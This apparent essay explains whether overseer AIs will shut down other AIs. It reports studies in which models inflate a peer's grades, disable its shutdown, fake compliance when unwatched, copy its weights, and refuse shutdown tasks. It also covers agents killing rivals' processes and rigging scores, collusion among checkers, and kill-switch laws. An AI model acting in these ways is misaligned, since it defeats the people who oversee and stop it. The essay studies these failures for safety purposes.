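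Records of ordinary use avoid this problem, but they have provided little evidence about shutdown so far. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had not seen this kind of misconduct in real use of Claude. It also describes a study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, of 180,000 transcripts of people using AI systems between October 2025 and March 2026. The centre found 698 cases, or about one in 260, in which a system acted against its user's intentions or did something deceptive or covert. That count covers many kinds of misbehaviour, so it doesn't show how often systems resist shutdown.

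## Will an AI shut down another AI when told to?

A capable overseer AI is no use if it won't act. Its operators may not notice, because it can protect another AI without tampering with the shutdown mechanism, for instance by reporting that a misbehaving agent works well. In 2026, several teams gave language models ordinary tasks that would lead to another model being shut down, and in many runs the models interfered with the shutdown.

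### An evaluator that won't fail its peer

The best-known of these studies, *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., ICML 2026), comes from Dawn Song's group at Berkeley. The group named the behaviour peer-preservation and tested eight models for it: Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic, Gemini 3 Pro and Flash from Google, GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, and three open-weight Chinese models (DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7). Each model worked as an agent at a fictional company, OpenBrain, and received an office task that involved a second agent, its peer. If the model did the task properly, the company would shut the peer down or delete its weights. Nobody told the model to protect the peer.

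A later preprint by the same group, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, sets out the six scenarios in detail. They test for four kinds of interference:

| Behaviour | The model's job | What counts as interference | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflating a score | Grade the peer's finances, or mark 20 of its answers | Passing work that should fail | The same job with no mention of shutdown |
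| Disabling the shutdown | Mark the answers, with access to the shutdown settings | Turning the shutdown off | None |
| Faking compliance | Mark the answers and shut the peer down if it fails | Sparing the peer more often when nobody is watching | The same job under supervision |
| Rescuing the weights | Move or delete files on a server due for retirement | Copying the peer's weights to another server | None |

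The researchers subtracted a baseline from the rates for inflated scores and faked compliance. Suppose a model passes a failing peer in 60% of runs when a fail means shutdown, and in 15% when the instructions don't mention shutdown. The reported rate would be 45%, which excludes the model's ordinary leniency. The researchers subtracted no baseline from the rates for disabling the shutdown and rescuing the weights, so those rates include any runs in which the model acted for an unrelated reason. They checked only that those rates were above zero.

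The peer never does anything in these scenarios. It consists of a name, either a record of its work or a weights file, and a note in the model's memory about their past interactions. According to the note, the two agents have played 47 rounds of simple economic games. In one game, a player hands over money, the amount triples, and the other player decides how much to give back. A cooperative peer gave back 60–70% and has a trust score of 9.5 out of 10. An uncooperative one gave back 5–15% and scores 2.1, and a third kind of peer scores 5.2. The researchers chose games because games are unrelated to the office task.

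All eight models protected the peer in some way. They did so more often when it had been cooperative, at rates of up to 99%, but they also protected peers they recognised as uncooperative. Protecting uncooperative peers is more worrying for anyone who needs an overseer, because an agent that has to be stopped probably won't have a good record.

The 99% figure is the highest rate, from one model showing one kind of behaviour towards the most cooperative peer. Kahn reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a cooperative peer in 99.7% of runs, and that Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights in up to 97%. Gemini 3 Pro is the only model he names as showing all four behaviours.

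Claude Haiku 4.5 instead openly refused tasks that would end in a peer's shutdown, called them unethical and argued that the peer deserved an appeal. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the shutdown. An overseer that refuses openly has still failed, but its operator knows at once and can stop the target another way. If an overseer quietly gives a dangerous agent a passing mark, the agent could keep running for months.

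Some models will shut down another AI when told to. Yang gave shutdown decisions to GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3 in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*. The models fell into three groups: those that worked around the shutdown, those that refused on principle, and those that complied fully. An operator who tests several models before choosing an overseer may therefore find one that will carry out a shutdown.

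### What an independent team found

An independent team repeated the Berkeley experiments on five of the eight models, with 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and peer. The team tested only behaviours that had been statistically significant in the original, so it could not find effects the original had missed.

In most scenarios, the models again protected a peer more when it had a better record. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, about as close as expected from 50 runs, which have a margin of error of up to 14 points either way.

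Gemini 3 Flash's results differed by more than 20 points. Potter's group had also rerun that model without changing its own software and got different results from those it had published. Google may have changed something on its side. The study's most striking figure, 99.7%, comes from the model with the least stable results.

The replication also found low rates in OLMo-3-7B, a small model whose developers have published its intermediate versions. Averaged over the three kinds of peer, the rates for the four behaviours added up to between 15% and 18%, an average of about 4% each.

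The replication differs most from the original in its interpretation. The team tested whether AI models favor other AIs, as the term "peer-preservation" suggests, by replacing the peer with a human employee who would be fired after a low score and keeping everything else the same. Across four models, the rates for humans and for AI peers did not differ significantly. The experiment was too small to rule out a slight difference, but a strong loyalty to other AIs should have shown up.

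This makes the behaviour less sinister, but an AI that won't shut down other AIs is still a poor choice for deciding on shutdowns, whatever the reason.

### Real software, plain instructions and a human colleague

In its preprint, the Berkeley group repeated the file tasks in Gemini CLI and OpenCode, two programs that developers use to run agents. The group gave the agents ordinary access to two working servers and ran each task 100 times. Kahn reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro often copied the peer's weights in this setting too.

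The weights file was fake because a real one would have been too large to copy repeatedly. In 16 runs, agents inspected the file closely and found almost nothing but zeros. In two of those runs, they also found the program that faked its size. The researchers saw no major change in behaviour as a result, but they warn that future tests will need to be more realistic as models get better at spotting simulations.

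The original file-deletion task did not forbid making a copy first, so the preprint also tests plain instructions. In one version, the company's policy says that the old files, including model weights, are no longer needed. In another, the user tells the model not to move any files between the servers. A further version replaces the weights with a customer database, because a careful human administrator might also save a huge file that nobody could recreate. If a model saves the database as often as it saves the weights, it is probably protecting valuable data rather than its peer.

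According to the preprint's full title, models resist "in defiance of user instructions", so they don't resist simply because nobody told them what the company wanted. That was largely why Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted its own shutdown.

In the preprint's next test, the model must choose between its peer and a person. Both have the same history with the model and the same trust score of 9.5. The model has to clear a server that holds the peer's weights and a file that matters to the person, such as research data or visa and tax documents. The second server has room for either the weights or the file, but not both.

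Some models refused to choose and moved company files off the second server to make room for both. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to delete an archive of customer transactions that the company had to keep by law. These runs fit the replication's finding better than the idea that models side with AI against people, since the models were trying to save both, although doing so would have harmed a third party.

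### Seventeen models with nothing to do

Much of the resistance that models show to their own shutdown comes from trying to finish a task. *Shutdown Sabotage Propensities in Multi-Agent Systems*, published by Amelie Knecht, Ulysse Schaller, Christopher Summerfield and Thilo Hagendorff on 23 September 2026, tested agents without that motive. The agents had no task that a shutdown would interrupt, according to etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026). The researchers only asked them to explore their surroundings, where another agent was about to be shut down.

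Across 17 models, agents interfered with the other agent's shutdown in 38.3% of runs, compared with 8.4% in control runs, according to Financial Express. As an average over many models, 38.3% is a better guide to typical behaviour than the Berkeley study's 99%. (The headline of Stuttgarter Zeitung's *KI-Agenten sabotieren ihre eigene Abschaltung und sprechen von Mord* (2026) has the agents sabotaging their own shutdown, but the figure refers to another agent's.)

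Neither Financial Express nor etailment explains what the control runs left out, so it is unclear what the comparison measures. If the controls put a single agent in the same surroundings with no other agent, then agents tamper with a shutdown mechanism they come across 8.4% of the time, and the presence of a partner accounts for the other 30 percentage points. If the controls left out something else, such as any sign that the shutdown was permanent, that would account for the difference instead.

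Interference was more common when the shutdown was harder to reverse and when more agents took part. It was less common when the other agent was a stranger or when the surroundings made shutdown seem routine. Explicitly banning interference reduced it but didn't eliminate it.

Giving the agents an unrelated task was the most effective remedy and stopped the interference almost completely. But interference rose again when the task itself triggered the shutdown, as an overseer AI's task would. So the remedy doesn't help with an overseer, though it will probably keep an agent with unrelated work, such as processing invoices, from interfering with other agents' shutdowns.

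Knecht and colleagues' main experiment also tested something slightly different from the Berkeley study. An agent that discovers a shutdown and blocks it hasn't disobeyed an order to shut down another AI. The variation in which the agent's task triggered the shutdown comes closer to testing how an AI would act as an overseer.

### Does a more capable overseer comply more often?

The independent replication tested five sizes of one model family, Qwen3.5, from 2 billion to 397 billion weights. The larger models protected the peer less, although the rates didn't fall steadily with size. The smallest model at first read the note about its peer in fewer than half of the runs, but it did so in 99% after the team added a reminder.

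That is mildly encouraging for using a capable model as an overseer. The team suggests that small models may learn less from their safety training, but also that larger models may be better at recognising a test. If so, the larger models might comply less often in real use than they did in the study.

Other comparisons don't show the same trend. Gemini 3 Pro is more capable than Gemini 3 Flash, yet Kahn describes its behaviour as the most extreme overall. When models in the replication could reason for longer before acting, Gemini 3 Flash protected its peer more, GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 protected it less, and Kimi K3 showed no consistent pattern.

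None of these studies appears to have varied the gap in capability between the overseer and the target. This is a serious omission because the popular hope is that a stronger AI will stop a weaker one. In the main Berkeley experiments, the model and its peer have the same model-family name. The preprint also reports tests with peers called Claude, Llama and "Alpha", an invented model, but only the name changes. In the Qwen experiment, the overseer got larger while the target remained the same set of files.

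The capability gap could make an overseer more or less willing to shut down its target. A much stronger overseer may see the target as a tool and shut it down without hesitation. Strangers got less protection in Knecht's study, so a very different kind of AI might get less too. But an overseer that sees a weak target as helpless may be more inclined to shield it. If the target is the stronger of the two, it could, unlike a file, argue for its survival.

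An experiment to settle this would not be hard to design. Researchers could take a small, a medium and a large model, and tell each one to shut down each of the others and a copy of itself. Running each of the nine pairings 50 times, for 450 runs in total, could detect large differences. The target should be a live system that can reply, as it could in a real shutdown.

### Loyalty, harm and loaded scenes

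Instrumental convergence does little to explain why a model would protect another one that can do nothing for it. A system with a long-term goal has reason to keep an ally running if the ally will help with that goal, but the peer in the Berkeley study has no part in the task and no way to help in return. An overseer can behave this way without valuing its own survival or having any goal that lasts beyond the session.

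Models learn from human writing, in which people stand by their friends and repay kindness. A model that imitates this would protect a cooperative peer more than an uncooperative one, protect strangers less than peers, and treat human colleagues much as it treats AI colleagues. All three predictions hold. Imitation explains less well why models also protected peers that had treated them badly.

Another possibility is that safety training teaches a model to avoid causing harm, and the model counts deleting an AI as harm. This explanation would also apply to uncooperative peers, since most people think it is wrong to kill even someone they dislike. It fits the finding that agents interfere more when a shutdown is harder to reverse. According to the Bulgarian news report *ИИ иска право на самозащита*, agents in Knecht's study invoked a right to self-defence. One called the shutdown attempted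 murder because the other system would lose data tied to its identity and memory.

Claude's refusals may have a similar source. Kahn points out that Anthropic's written principles for Claude include not helping people harm others. "Others" seems to mean humans, but Anthropic also promises in the document to try to preserve the weights of models it retires. A model could conclude from this that deleting weights is a serious matter.

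The evidence from OLMo-3-7B gives less support to this explanation. The replication tested the model after each of three stages of training that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. If this training taught the model to protect peers, the combined rate should have risen from stage to stage, but it stayed roughly level at 16.3%, 17.5% and 15.1%. Within that rate, weight copying fell from 9.1% to 2.8% and faked compliance rose from 0.7% to 5.0%. However, the raw model can't use tools, so the first test came after the first stage, and the model may already have learned to protect peers during that stage. The evidence is also limited to one small model.

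The scenarios also push models towards noticing the peer. In the Berkeley study, the instructions tell the model to read its memory, which contains only its history with the peer. Anyone given that note just before a grading job might assume it was supposed to matter. The prompt also urges the model to gather all relevant information and make a plan. The company's name may be another cue, because OpenBrain is the AI company in *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast, written as a story, about AI systems escaping human control. The preprint also tests the names of the models' real developers in place of OpenBrain.

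Knecht's results suggest that such cues have a strong effect. An unrelated task could easily keep the subject of another agent's survival from coming up, but it's hard to see why it would almost eliminate a deep commitment to that survival.

The independent team used another language model to sort Kimi K2.5's written reasoning. In 99% of the transcripts with interference, Kimi K2.5 recognised the conflict with its instructions and gave a reason to go ahead anyway. This is only moderate evidence that the models weren't simply confused about what their instructions required, because it relies on a language model's sorting and written reasoning may not show what caused the behaviour.

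The findings fit together reasonably well if cues determine whether a model considers the peer's fate, and ideas about loyalty and harm then influence what it does. If so, an operator can make compliance more likely by presenting shutdowns as routine, keeping the target's weights and telling the overseer so, and choosing an overseer that has never worked with the target. The operator could also have one system score an agent without telling that system what the score is for. These measures don't help much if people need to delete every copy of a dangerous model, because an overseer would probably resist that order most.

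### Would capable AIs side with one another?

An overseer might also spare its target because the two have struck a deal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, argued in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) that if twenty superintelligent systems with different goals shared the world with humanity, the twenty would naturally cooperate with each other and leave humanity out.

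In his example, one AI designs tiny machines and another checks the designs for danger. The designer's secret goal is to fill the universe with staples, and the checker's is to fill it with paperclips. The checker may fail as a safeguard despite this difference, because the designer can commit itself to sharing the universe equally with any checker that lets its design through. A checker able to verify that commitment would do better to accept.

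Suppose the checker gets 1 unit of what it wants by reporting the design, and 50 units by letting it through if the designer keeps its promise. The checker expects to gain by staying silent if it thinks the designer has more than a 2% chance of keeping that promise. The two AIs can make this deal even if their goals conflict. A checker that wants paperclips, for example, would get far more of them from half the universe than people would ever have given it.

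The engineer and futurist Eric Drexler thinks collusion is much easier to prevent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) and later essays, he argues that people can use many AI systems that have different training, information and roles, work on narrow tasks, and share no memory. One system proposes a plan, others look for flaws in it, and they may never learn which other systems are involved. To collude, the systems would all have to want the same outcome, recognise the opportunity and trust each other, and a single honest report could expose them.

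Suppose a dangerous plan gets through only if ten checkers all stay silent, and each has a 90% chance of staying silent. If they decide independently, all ten stay silent only 35% of the time. If they are ten copies of one model looking at the same information, they may all decide alike, which would bring the figure closer to 90%. Much therefore depends on how different the checkers are. Models from rival companies may still behave alike, since they learn from much of the same text, and the Berkeley group found peer-preservation in every family it tested.

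Yudkowsky assumes that the systems have lasting goals of their own and enough insight to verify each other's commitments, which he says excludes systems of roughly human intelligence. Drexler assumes that people can keep each system's task narrow and that the systems don't develop hidden long-term goals, or at least that such goals don't line up across systems. Experiments on present models can't settle the dispute, but they show some of the relevant behavior.

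Hundreds of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face cooperated and shared what they learned. The incident supports Drexler's precautions more than it counts against them, because almost all of them were missing. Many of the agents ran on the same model, had the same aim and could use a shared message board.

Machine's *Anthropic agents launch "turf wars" and get locked into "conflict loops"* (2026) describes an Anthropic test of agents with conflicting goals. The agents shared a computer system and were told to rewrite the same program in different programming languages. None knew at first that the others existed. Within four hours of noticing one another, they decided that their rivals were interfering on purpose and began shutting down each other's processes, though nobody had told them to. Evidently, models that hesitate to shut down a trusted peer can be willing to stop another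 agent that gets in the way of their work.

So far this supports Drexler, but the outcome depended on the model. According to Inc. Russia, agents running on Claude Mythos 5 ended 98% of these conflicts with a truce, while the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 mostly settled them by force. In some runs, three agents agreed to hold a tournament in which the losers would give way, even if that meant not doing what their users had asked. In several of these, a Mythos 5 agent proposed scoring rules that looked neutral but favoured itself.

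Agents with incompatible orders made a bargain at their users' expense, and the newer model was much better at making peace. If the pattern continues, giving an overseer and its target different goals may protect people less as both become more capable. However, a truce is usually better than a fight, and a tournament between programming agents is very different from dividing up the universe. The agents also cheated over the scores, which could make such bargains harder to repeat, because agents that try to exploit each other have reason to distrust the next deal.

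*Colosseum* (2026) audits teams of agents for collusion on jobs such as assigning software repairs and transferring hospital patients. It examines the agents' messages and measures regret, the gap between the team's best possible result and its actual one. If agents discuss a conspiracy but then do their jobs, the messages would reveal the discussion but there would be no regret. Regret could be the only sign of collusion that agents don't discuss.

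*Sticky Collusion* (2026) tests whether a reset can break up a colluding group. Pairs of agents develop a habit of approving each other's work without the complete records the rules require. The researchers then stop rewarding this, wipe one agent's memory, or wipe both agents' memories. A fresh agent normally rejects work with incomplete records, so if a wiped agent starts approving such work alongside a partner that remembers the old arrangement, the partner has passed the habit on. In that case, an overseer could not end the collusion by resetting one agent at a time.

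People can also lose control of a group of agents that have no agreement with each other. In the advertising example from Agrawal and colleagues, two agents that can't communicate both stop waiting for their manager.

Peer-preservation can occur without a bargain between models. In the Berkeley study, models protected peers that offered them nothing, even peers with a record of taking advantage of them. Drexler's precautions work by making conspirators unsure of one another, so they may do little about an overseer that spares its target without being asked. Using overseers from different developers may help, because models differ in how they respond to the same order. If one overseer refuses to act or passes an agent that should have failed, the second might not do the same, though an operator would have to test both on real shutdown orders to find out.

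## Who can stop the AI that does the stopping?

Suppose a company can't stop its invoice agent and brings in a more capable overseer AI to do it. If the overseer misbehaves, the company needs a way to stop it too. If only a still more capable AI can do that, the company has the same problem with a more dangerous system, and adding more overseers never solves it.

This regress rests on the premise that only a stronger AI can stop an AI. One response is to accept the premise and try to build a final overseer that nobody will ever need to stop. Another is to look for a way to stop an AI with something no stronger than it is, such as a rival, a simple program or a person.

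### A guardian with fixed goals

In 2012, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel asked whether humanity should build an "AI Nanny", a system somewhat more intelligent than people. It would keep anyone from creating a more dangerous AI until people understood the risks better. It would watch the world through a global surveillance network and control many robots. Probably nobody could stop it, so the outcome would depend on its goals.

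Goertzel wanted those goals to be fixed and limited. The Nanny would have strong inhibitions against changing its goals, quickly making itself more intelligent, or doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. It would also have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

These limits are the best thing about the proposal. Designers have some reason to expect a system that will hardly change to behave after launch as it did in their tests, but much less reason to expect this of one that will soon redesign itself.

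But people would find it very hard to correct a mistake in the Nanny's goals. The Nanny would have orders to prevent technologies that threaten its work, which would include an AI built to switch it off. It would also be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, so no rival could oppose it. And its goals would have to stay fixed for a long time. With a 0.1% chance of a harmful shift each year, the chance of one within 200 years would be about 18%. When the Nanny handed over control, somebody would have to make sure that its successor was safe, and the regress would start again.

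### A chain from weak to strong

Stuart Armstrong, who later developed utility indifference, proposed a more gradual approach in *Chaining God* (2007). He imagined a chain of AI systems that starts near human level and ends far beyond human understanding. People can judge whether the first system is trustworthy, the first can judge the second, which is only slightly more capable, and so on up to the last, which people can't judge themselves.

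Each system in the chain judges whether a stronger one is trustworthy, and should do so before anyone gives the stronger system much access. Each system must also report its judgment honestly and use roughly the same standard of trustworthiness as people do. If the fourth system uses a different standard, the fifth may meet it perfectly and still be dangerous to people.

Errors accumulate along the chain. If each link preserves 99% of what people want, ten links preserve about 90% and a hundred preserve about 37%. This seems to favour a short chain, but a short chain has large gaps in capability between links, and a system is more likely to misjudge another that is far above it.

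Some invented numbers illustrate the trade-off. Suppose every link has a 0.1% chance of passing on the wrong standard, however small the gap. Suppose also that a person judging the final system directly would have a 40% chance of misjudging it, and that halving a gap cuts the chance of misjudgment to a quarter of its previous value.

| Links in the chain | Chance that some link passes on the wrong standard | Chance that some link misjudges the next system | Chance that the chain fails |
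|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 40% | 40% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 8% | 8% |
| 20 | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| 100 | 10% | 0.4% | 10% |

Twenty links do best here, but they still leave a 4% chance that the final system isn't what people wanted.

Joshua Engels and colleagues studied chains of this kind in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025). They measured how well weaker language models oversee stronger ones in four games, then estimated how often a chain would succeed if the final system were 400 Elo points above the first overseer. The estimate was about 52% for a game based on debate, but only 9% to 14% for the other three, which included finding a flaw that another model had hidden in code. The games were simple, and better methods of oversight may raise these rates, but they are all far below 99%.

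### Rivals that report one another

The science-fiction writer David Brin would rather have many AI systems watch one another than have one system watch the rest. In *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else* (2023), he argues that societies restrain powerful people mainly by setting them against each other, as in courts and markets. Someone who faces a clever lawyer, for example, hires another. Brin wants AI systems to have registered identities, so that they can be held to account, and to earn rewards for reporting one another's misdeeds.

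If rival AIs watched each other in a circle, with A watching B, B watching C and C watching A, there would be no need for an endless chain of overseers. Each system would only have to gain more by reporting a misdeed than by joining in, and the systems would have to stay close enough in power that none could ignore the others. They would not have to be kind or corrigible. The main objection is that they might collude, or that one might become so much more powerful that the others' reports no longer matter.

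Rivals may also accuse too many harmless systems. Suppose ten AI systems review 10,000 plans, of which ten are harmful. Each reviewer reports a harmful plan 30% of the time and a harmless one 1% of the time. If they judge independently, a harmful plan has a 97% chance of being reported at least once. But about 955 harmless plans would also be reported, so only about one in a hundred reported plans would be harmful.

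If two reports were required, far fewer harmless plans would come under suspicion, about 43, and the reviewers would still catch eight or nine of the ten harmful ones. The improvement will be smaller if the reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. Someone also has to judge the accusations, and if people can't follow the evidence, they will have to trust an AI to do it.

### A guardrail without goals

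Yoshua Bengio would give the overseer no goals of its own. In 2025, he and his colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts but doesn't act. One part produces theories about how the world works, and another uses them to answer questions with probabilities. When Scientist AI serves as a guardrail for an agent, it estimates the probability that a proposed action would cause serious harm and blocks the action if that probability is above a limit people have set.

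A system with no goals about the future has no reason to resist shutdown or to make a deal with the agent it judges. Its operators could switch it off even if it were far more capable than they are. This assumes that training can produce such a system. A system trained to predict accurately might learn to make the world more predictable, which would amount to a goal. Bengio and his colleagues hope to prevent this by keeping the effects of the system's answers out of its training.

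Switching off a guardrail may let the agent behind it run unchecked. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) explains that automatic shutdown systems in chemical plants commonly move the plant to a safe state if they lose power or signal. A guardrail could likewise block everything when it stops working. But the paper also describes malware built to reprogram safety controllers, found in a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017. A guardrail would be an attractive target too, both for human attackers and for the agent it restrains.

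The main objection to Scientist AI as an overseer is that it can block only the actions that pass through it. It can't remove a copy of the target from somebody else's computers, and a developer who finds it inconvenient can leave it out. Someone could also turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve some aim and taking that action.

A guardrail that judges each action separately can also miss danger that builds up over many actions. If an agent takes 1,000 actions that each have a 0.5% chance of causing harm, every one passes a 1% limit. But if the risks are independent, the chance that at least one causes harm is still over 99%. Perez warns of an assistant that drifts from its task through a series of reasonable steps. He cites a study in which a simple monitor detected about 95% of violations, on average almost four steps in advance. This suggests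 that a guardrail that follows the whole sequence might do much better.

### A stop that people hold

People could also keep the final power to stop the AI for themselves, and they wouldn't necessarily have to outwit it. As Perez points out, a language model's output does nothing until the harness, the software around the model, carries it out. Whoever controls the harness can cancel the model's credentials, close its accounts or cut its connection, whatever the model writes. This works for almost any goal the model might have, as long as it can't reach these controls or get another program to act for it.

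The assumptions are mostly about people. Somebody has to notice the danger, have permission to act, and act. Perez describes an accident in February 2026 at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, where an escalator trapped a man by his clothing. The escalator had a marked stop button, but riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped it. The man died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign to remind riders about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes.

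Training doesn't always help this much. Pilots are supposed to abandon a landing if their approach is unstable, but they do so in only about 3% of unstable approaches. People who supervise a reliable machine tend to lose concentration and to trust it over their own judgement. An AI could make this worse by giving its supervisors misleading evidence. A human stop is therefore less useful against an AI that seems to be working well than against one that people already know to be dangerous.

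Stopping an AI can also be too easy. Perez cites an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because it was told to by a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. An overseer AI that accepted orders this readily could be switched off by the AI it was meant to stop, or turned against a harmless one.

### Kill-switch laws in late 2026

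American lawmakers mostly want people to hold the power to stop an AI, and since the Hugging Face attack they have been trying to decide who those people should be. On 23 July 2026, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026).

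The bill would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to limit or disable a system, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). Violations could cost up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The Ukrainian broadcaster Channel 24, citing Politico, reports that the bill covers companies with at least $500 million in annual technology revenue and models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train.

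The bill defines a loss-of-control scenario as one in which a model takes a dangerous action that its developer did not intend, according to HuffPost Greece's *HΠΑ*. This spares officials from having to prove anything about the model's goals, but a developer's intentions can be unclear too. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that by most accounts the agents in the Hugging Face attack had done what they were directed to do. He doubts that the government could use such a law quickly enough to stop an attack, and he fears that companies would meet the legal minimum instead of competing on safety.

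Congress had not passed any law of this kind by early October, when Perez finished his article. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further. Their bill, cited in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026), would ban artificial superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. A ban would avoid the regress by keeping anyone from building the strongest AIs, whether as overseers or targets.

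California has moved faster, at least on paper. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down certain powerful models completely. On 18 September 2026, he revived the idea with an executive order that gave officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to the law. The order did not itself require a kill switch, as CBS News reported in *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. One task it set was to work out how an independent organisation could keep checking that the switch works, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026).

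Newsom's order also asked for rules that would widen the range of incidents companies must report to include losses of control like the recent hackings. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that existing state law sets a high bar for what counts as a reportable incident.

The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends that the state have the authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* explains that officials would use the shutdown power when a company refuses to contain its own system.

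To order an emergency shutdown under the proposal described in UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people will lose control. Their order would take effect at once, and the company could challenge it in court. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, lift the order when the danger has passed and investigate afterwards.

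The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan adds that companies would have to plan shutdowns with their cloud providers. Independent testers would regularly check that a model can't resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. The newspaper concedes that models already running on independent servers are hard to disable.

The auditors who test AI systems also need supervision. A METR staff member told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the AI companies. CalMatters reports that the advisers therefore want the state to license auditors, revoke the licences of those who lack independence or expertise, and consider assigning auditors to companies.

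None of this is law yet. California's legislators can propose new bills from 7 December. Xavier Becerra, who will succeed Newsom as governor, has promised to work quickly with them on "real shutdown authority".

### What was missing when nobody stopped an AI

A kill-switch law can require a means of stopping an AI, give someone the authority to use it, or both. Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, tried to find out which of these was missing in past cases. He took about 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and analyzed 1,213 of them.

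Two language models from different companies independently coded each incident, following rules that Perez had fixed in advance. They recorded what, if anything, had stopped the AI system and who had done it. If nobody had stopped it, they judged whether anyone could have. When a stop was possible but didn't happen, the analysis identified whether the legal authority or the technical capacity to stop the system was missing.

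Nobody stopped the system in about 80% of the incidents (roughly 970). In cases such as deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, somebody usually had some practical way to intervene, but nobody had clear legal authority to use it. For physical harms and for agents, people mostly lacked the technical capacity to stop the system. Stops were more common when the system was more autonomous.

The first result doesn't show that a better legal rule would have prevented most of the harm. For example, stopping the program that made a deepfake won't remove copies that have already been published. Judging whether a stop was possible also takes some guesswork when the only evidence is a report written afterwards. Both models' judgments may depend on the same guesses, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between two people who investigated the incident separately.

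Perez also examined forty laws and other instruments for governing AI. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping a system, and none fully specified how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when the system may run again. These gaps matter most for agents, because control of them is divided. The developer can withdraw the model, the company using the agent can cancel its access, and the cloud provider can turn off the computers, but each may be unable to stop everything the agent has started.

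Perez's findings imply that an overseer AI would help with only part of the problem. It might be faster than a person at finding every program an agent has started, which would supply some of the missing technical capacity. But however capable it is, it has no more legal authority than the people who use it. A company's overseer has no right to break into a fraudster's server to stop an agent that sends the company false invoices.

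The law could give an overseer AI the right to stop another AI, or let a public agency use an overseer to do so. Lawmakers would then have to decide what evidence justifies a stop and whose judgement counts. If only the overseer can understand the evidence, the official who signs the order isn't really making the decision.

### The cost of stopping the wrong system

A shutdown can do a lot of damage even when people make the decision. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign nationals, so it withdrew both models for everyone. It restored access in stages and made Fable 5 available worldwide again on 1 July.

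The government issued the order in response to a method of getting around the models' safeguards. Anthropic argued that the method was narrow and already known, and that other public models had comparable abilities. According to Perez, the government disclosed no specific national-security finding. Whether or not the order was justified, it cut off many more people than it named.

Some systems are also dangerous to stop abruptly. A refinery holds hot material under pressure, and cutting the power at the wrong moment can cause the explosion or leak that the operators wanted to prevent. Perez imagines an agent that diverts electricity from a country's desalination plants. Stopping the agent doesn't restart the plants, and people may be short of drinking water for days.

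An overseer AI therefore needs to weigh the harm it might prevent against the cost of being wrong. If a wrongful stop costs *C*, and a justified one costs nothing and prevents a loss of *L*, stopping the target is worthwhile on average when the probability *p* that it is dangerous satisfies

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

Suppose the invoice agent might be about to make fraudulent payments of $990,000. If wrongly pausing it for an hour costs $10,000, pausing is worthwhile whenever the probability of fraud is above 1%. If the shortest stop the overseer can order is a whole day, and a wrongful one costs $100,000, the probability has to be above about 9%. So it makes sense to let an AI order a short, reversible pause on much weaker evidence than it would need for a long shutdown.

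A low threshold also means many false alarms. If an overseer pauses agents that each have a 2% probability of fraud, it will be wrong 49 times out of 50, even if its estimates are perfect. Those mistakes may be worth making, but only if the operators expect them and don't turn the overseer off in frustration. The overseer's objective must also penalize false alarms. If its developers reward it only for preventing harm, it will stop agents too often, like the protector that disabled every coffee robot.

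California's rules for oil refineries suggest a way to divide authority over shutdowns. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, the state required employers to let any employee recommend a shutdown because of a safety hazard. The qualified operator in charge of the unit has the authority to order one. An overseer AI could have the employee's role, plus the power to pause the target for a few minutes while the operator decides. This would not be enough against a target that can mislead the operator during the pause or do irreversible harm as soon as the pause ends.

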